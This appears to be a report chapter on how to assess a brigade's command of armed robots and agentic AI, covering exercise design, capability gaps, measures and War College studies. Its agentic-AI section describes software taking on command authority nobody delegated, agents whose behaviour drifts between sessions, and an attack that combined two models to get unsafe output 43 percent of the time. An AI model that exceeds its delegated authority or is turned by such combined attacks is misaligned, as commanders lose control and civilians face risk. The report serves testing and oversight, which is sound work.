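| Which opponent? | A trained team that flies its own drones and jams the brigade's links for up to half of the exercise |
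| Under what conditions? | 72 hours in and around a town, with actors playing civilians |
| What counts as success? | The brigade takes the town, at least 95 percent of stop orders work in time, and no machine attacks a civilian |

The four guns have a human on the loop, a category missing from the War College's lists. The measure of success has to include taking the town, because a brigade could avoid every wrong attack by not using its robots.

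Someone other than the brigade commander should set the thresholds before the exercise, because a staff that chooses them afterward can describe almost any result as a pass. Even a clear pass would show readiness only under similar conditions, so it would not show that a division could command ten times as many machines.

### What is the force missing?

If a brigade fails, Army planners often use a checklist called DOTMLPF-P to find out why. The letters stand for doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Under each heading, planners ask what the force lacks.

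| Heading | Example of a gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | No procedure for a unit whose armed robots lose their link | Write one that covers both the robots and the troops near them |
| Organization | No office is responsible for how the Army uses autonomous weapons | Give one of the Army's training centers the job |
| Training | Crews practice only with working radios | Jam the links in every major exercise |
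| Materiel | Drones and ground robots need different control stations | Buy machines with a common interface |
| Leadership | Officers learn to lead people but not to judge when to rely on a machine | Add faulty machine advice to officers' courses |
| Personnel | The brigade has ten trained drone supervisors and needs 24 | Create a career field and fill the posts |
| Facilities | The training area does not allow jamming | Use a simulator or another range |
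| Policy | Commanders have little guidance on when they may use an autonomous weapon | Publish conditions for use |

Several of these gaps are documented in published reports, and the others are illustrations. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon's directive covers how to get an autonomous weapon approved but includes little on how to employ it. He wants a lead organization for these weapons and suggests the Army's centers for artillery or aviation for the role. The leadership gap comes from *Closer Than You Think*, an October 2017 War College report in which White found that the Army's model for developing leaders concentrated on relationships between people.

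The figure of 24 supervisors assumes that one person supervises five drones, so the brigade's 40 drones need eight supervisors at a time, or 24 over three eight-hour shifts. Deveraux also proposes an additional skill identifier, a code in a soldier's record that shows a particular qualification. Without one, the Army would find it hard to count its trained supervisors. The robotics career fields mentioned in the November 2026 memo on the new autonomous warfare command may help close this gap.

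A gap in one area often causes trouble in another. A new lost-link procedure is no use if the robots have no setting that matches it, or if crews never practice it. Jeffrey Caton's 2015 study of autonomous weapons, published by the U.S. Army War College, cites the Defense Science Board's finding that forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often received unmanned systems before anyone had fully worked out how to use them. It also cites a survey in which US officers ranked strategy and doctrine for robots as the third least important matter to settle. Buying the machine first is understandable in a war, but it leaves the unit to work out the other seven areas in the field.

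DOTMLPF-P does not rank the gaps, so a staff could close several minor ones and leave the one that made the brigade fail. To avoid this, the assessor can trace each failure in the exercise to its cause and start with the gaps that caused the worst failures.

### Would the remedy work?

If the exercise shows that nobody can stop the 12 armed robots when the enemy jams their links, military planners commonly judge a proposed remedy by three tests. It is suitable if it would solve the problem, feasible if the force has the people, money, equipment and time to carry it out, and acceptable if the benefit justifies the cost and risk, including legal and political risk.

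Training more supervisors would not be suitable, because a larger staff still can't send an order over a jammed link. Relay drones that carry the signal around the jammer would be suitable, but if the brigade needs 12 relays and owns four, the plan is not feasible this year. Software that makes each robot hold fire after ten seconds without contact would be suitable and probably feasible, but an enemy could then stop all 12 robots from firing with a jammer. A commander might accept that in a crowded town but reject it for robots that guard a base.

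A remedy has to be suitable, feasible and acceptable, so an inexpensive plan that doesn't solve the problem fails. Experiments can provide evidence about suitability and feasibility. Acceptability depends more on judgment, and whoever makes that judgment needs the authority to accept the risk.

In *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College, Hetherington (2021) used criteria from the US joint planning manual to compare four options: autonomous munitions, fully autonomous aircraft, semi-autonomous aircraft with a human in the loop, and semi-autonomous aircraft with a human on the loop. He found uses for all four but recommended prioritizing autonomous munitions and aircraft with a human on the loop because they best fitted force plans centered on 2035.

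Hetherington also wrote down his position before his research and updated his recommendation at the end, so readers can see whether the work changed his mind. More studies should do this. His evidence came from a case study of American and Chinese capabilities and from interviews with professionals. These methods are better for finding objections to a plan than for showing that a machine would work.

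### What can each method show?

An assessor can study the brigade's lost-link problem in at least four ways. The table gives invented results for a scenario in which an enemy cuts contact with the armed robots for ten minutes.

| Method | What it might reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert study | The brigade's orders do not cover the situation | How the staff would behave |
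| Wargame | The commander assumes the robots have stopped and sends infantry past them | Whether the robots would really have stopped |
| Technical test | In 300 trials, the robots hold fire on time in 296 | Whether anyone at headquarters would notice the lost link |
| Field experiment | The staff take four minutes to notice | How often rare faults occur |

Expert studies are inexpensive and can cover a whole subject, including law and budgets, but their conclusions depend on what the experts already know. Wargames are better at showing how people make decisions when an opponent responds. The designers of the escalation games, like those of most games, had to decide how the machines would behave, so a game cannot establish a machine's error rate.

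Technical tests can repeat one event hundreds of times, which is the best way to find faults that occur once in 50 or 100 attempts. But engineers usually run them with a calm operator who knows that a test is under way. A field experiment brings together the machines, the staff and an opposing team. It comes closest to answering the War College's question, but it is expensive, and a three-day exercise may produce only a few examples of each problem.

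The Army once had a unit for this purpose, a special brigade at Fort Bliss, Texas, that tried out parts of the Future Combat Systems program with soldiers and with crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The program, which Caton puts at $200 billion, was supposed to connect 18 systems, ten of them unmanned, through one network. Caton considers the brigade's trials probably the best attempt up to 2015 to work out doctrine for a force that mixes soldiers and robots, although they involved few of either. The Army cancelled the program in June 2009 and salvaged little of the work.

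Two years later, the Army held an exercise called MUSIC I at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where crewed and uncrewed aircraft worked together. According to Caton, the program office used the lessons to improve the usability, reliability and integration of its equipment. These lessons concern the control stations more than the commanders who depend on them.

The methods work best in sequence. An expert study can identify the lost-link problem cheaply, and a wargame can show which decisions it would affect. Engineers can then test what the robots do when the link fails, and a field experiment can test the robots and staff together. If the staff in the experiment take four minutes to notice a lost link, the next wargame should use that figure instead of a guess.

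### What should an assessor measure?

Most of the measures for the invented brigade are simple fractions, but each can give a false impression.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | Time from request to decision, compared with the time available | A good average can hide a few very slow decisions |
| Stop orders obeyed in time | Orders that take effect before the harm, divided by all stop orders | It ignores stop orders that nobody thought to give |
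| Wrong engagements | Attacks on friendly or civilian objects, divided by all attacks | It falls to zero if the brigade never fires |
| Performance after communications fail | Tasks completed under jamming, divided by the same tasks completed with working links | It can hide a serious breach of the robots' limits |
| Errors caught | Planted false recommendations that operators reject, divided by all that the assessor planted | Operators may look harder if they expect a trick |
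| Known controller | Spot checks in which the staff name the right controller of a machine, divided by all spot checks | The controller may have authority but no working link |

Averages are especially misleading for approval times. Suppose officers have 60 seconds for each of ten decisions. They make nine of them in 10 seconds each and the last in 200. The average is 29 seconds, well within the limit, even though one decision came 140 seconds late. An assessor should also report the share of decisions that met the deadline, which here is 90 percent.

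The second measure is also insufficient on its own. If operators recognize 80 percent of the situations in which they should stop a robot, and 90 percent of their orders then work in time, the brigade prevents only 72 percent of the attacks it should prevent. Better radios would help more orders work in time but would not help operators recognize when to give them, which depends more on training, displays and workload.

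An exercise may include too few stop orders to show that a brigade meets the 95 percent requirement, even if every order works. A brigade whose true success rate was only 90 percent would still have about a 12 percent chance of succeeding on 20 out of 20 orders (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 95 percent, the assessor needs 59 successes without a failure. A 99 percent requirement would take 299 with the same confidence.

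A brigade is unlikely to give 299 stop orders in three days, so the assessor can use technical tests to show that the robots obey and use the field exercise to find out whether people give the orders. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the robot does not change between them.

### Testing agentic AI in a headquarters

That assumption is weaker for agentic AI, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it launched the Agent Network in June 2026. Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examined how much confidence current testing methods could justify in such software.

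Richard and colleagues first identify what authority people have handed over. They treat command as setting the intent and starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions while events unfold. This definition of control is narrower than the usual one, but it gives an assessor something to look for. For example, software that reorders the priorities of several headquarters when the situation changes is exercising control. If no officer decided to give it that authority, the software acquired it by default.

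Software can also gain influence without giving orders. For example, if it selects which sensors to consult, it affects what the commander knows. Richard and colleagues therefore ask who decides, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An assessor could answer these questions for a headquarters before and after it adopts the software, and compare the answers with what the commander meant to delegate.

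In one invented case, an agent proposes two transfers. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second, an hour before the main attack, moves the unit screening it. A conventional test might class both as "unit reassignments" and check only one. Because the second transfer could leave the attackers exposed, the tester has to know the limits of the agent's authority as well as the format of its output.

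Richard and colleagues would judge a headquarters by eight criteria. The first four are the quality of its information, its awareness of the situation, its understanding of what the situation means, and how consistently different staffs share that understanding. The other four are whether decisions are good, whether they are timely, whether they are coordinated, and whether operators rely on the software only as much as its performance justifies.

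The last criterion is the hardest to measure. Operators approve more recommendations when the software improves, but also when approval becomes a habit, so a 99 percent approval rate could result from either. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Planting errors among the recommendations would also help, because an attentive operator should reject them.

The main concern is whether test results justify claims about the system in use. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently in June than it did in January, even if nobody has updated its software. Proposed measures include running the same task many times to measure normal variation, giving test evidence an expiry condition, and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Some methods also compare the working system with a frozen copy of the version that testers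 approved. A certificate that expires would be inconvenient for commanders, but it makes more sense than a permanent one for a system that keeps changing.

Testing each agent separately is not enough either. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve military software, so the percentages are weak evidence about a headquarters' systems, but it shows why a tester should examine the whole combination.

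Richard and colleagues offer a framework but report no trials of their own. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, held about a dozen interviews, mostly with people they knew, and derived ten claims that a tester might try to support. They infer most of the problems from the properties of agentic software and acknowledge that classified programs may already have solved some of these problems.

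They also leave out the assessment of human supervision, because it needs methods from human factors research that their review did not cover. This is the most important omission for the War College's question, because an Army that supported all ten claims would know much more about its software but still not know whether its officers could supervise it.

### What did the War College's own studies conclude?

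The War College's own studies of robots and command include the three already mentioned and *Robotics and Military Operations*, a 2018 volume edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal. The volume contains three papers from a conference held in Canada in May 2015.

| Study | Basis | Data or judgment? | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caton, 2015 | Official figures, policies and earlier studies | Data on numbers and budgets, judgment on command | Autonomy varies during a mission, so planners should not treat it as a fixed property of a machine |
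| White, 2017 | A six-month project by students and faculty | Mostly judgment | Military use of AI and autonomous systems is inevitable, and the Army should prepare now |
| Braun and colleagues, 2018 | Conference papers | Judgment | Useful and lawful autonomous weapons are not close |
| Deveraux, 2026 | Policy analysis with historical and invented missions | Judgment | Rules should cover human decisions throughout an engagement, not just its last moments |

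According to Caton's survey, American forces had 162 ground robots in combat in 2004 and over 7,000 by 2012. For 2014 to 2018, however, the Pentagon planned to give ground systems less than 1 percent of the development money for unmanned systems and less than 2 percent of the procurement money, with over 90 percent of both going to aircraft. These figures show that the Army acquired its robots quickly, largely with temporary wartime funds, and had little money planned for their successors, but they don't measure how well anyone commanded the robots.

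Caton wants planners to identify when a machine is supposed to act by itself and when it might do so by accident, for example because an enemy attacks its communications link. He would also require fail-safe modes for every phase of a mission. His advice is a judgment, but an assessor could easily turn it into a test by cutting the hypothetical brigade's links once in each phase and observing what happens.

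White and Braun's volumes differ on how soon the problem will arrive. In the 2018 volume, the engineer Simon Monckton predicted that a tactically useful and legally permissible system would not be feasible for the foreseeable future. According to the 2017 report, however, opponents were already pursuing such systems with fewer constraints. Monckton wrote his paper some time before it was published, and thousands of drones in Ukraine can now find and strike targets without continuous control. His forecast about usefulness now looks wrong, but the drones' existence does not show whether they would meet his legal condition.

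The 2017 report quotes a military historian's view that predictions are worth little beyond 20 years, but it looks ahead to between 2035 and 2050. White warns that requiring a human in the loop could make future weapons vulnerable, and the chapter on swarms recommends relaxing the Pentagon's directive. Its evidence includes demonstrations in which one operator controlled up to 500 drones. Like the Fort Campbell trial, these demonstrations did not test whether the operator would notice a wrong target.

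The recommendation also relies on White's strict reading of the directive, in which it requires positive human involvement for every autonomous weapon and bans autonomous lethal force against people. But the 2012 directive's restriction on targeting people applied to the supervised defensive weapons it exempted from senior review, and its general requirement for appropriate human judgment does not require a human to control each drone in a swarm. Relaxing the directive might therefore fail the test of suitability, because the obstacle it would remove was smaller than the researchers thought.

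In Braun and colleagues' 2018 volume, Elinor Sloan points out that the United States dropped its long-standing objection to unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A government could loosen its rules on autonomous weapons just as quickly. An assessor could therefore change the brigade's rules of engagement on the second day of an exercise, from human approval of every attack to a human power of veto, and see whether the staff can still manage.

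Deveraux would assess people before they activate a weapon. His framework covers staff certification, authority to launch, restrictions on use, and accountability when something goes wrong. He argues that a certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has exercised the judgment the directive requires, and he warns against keeping the authority to launch at unnecessarily high levels. Delegating that authority would be practical for a brigade that may lose contact with its superiors, but a certificate shows only that officers passed a course.

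Deveraux's most useful proposal for future assessments is a database of mishaps, similar to the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. It could eventually supply the figures on mistaken engagements that the War College's studies lack. However, Deveraux treats missile defense as human-machine teaming and separates it from the use of autonomous weapons, so a database that followed his division could leave out accidents like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.
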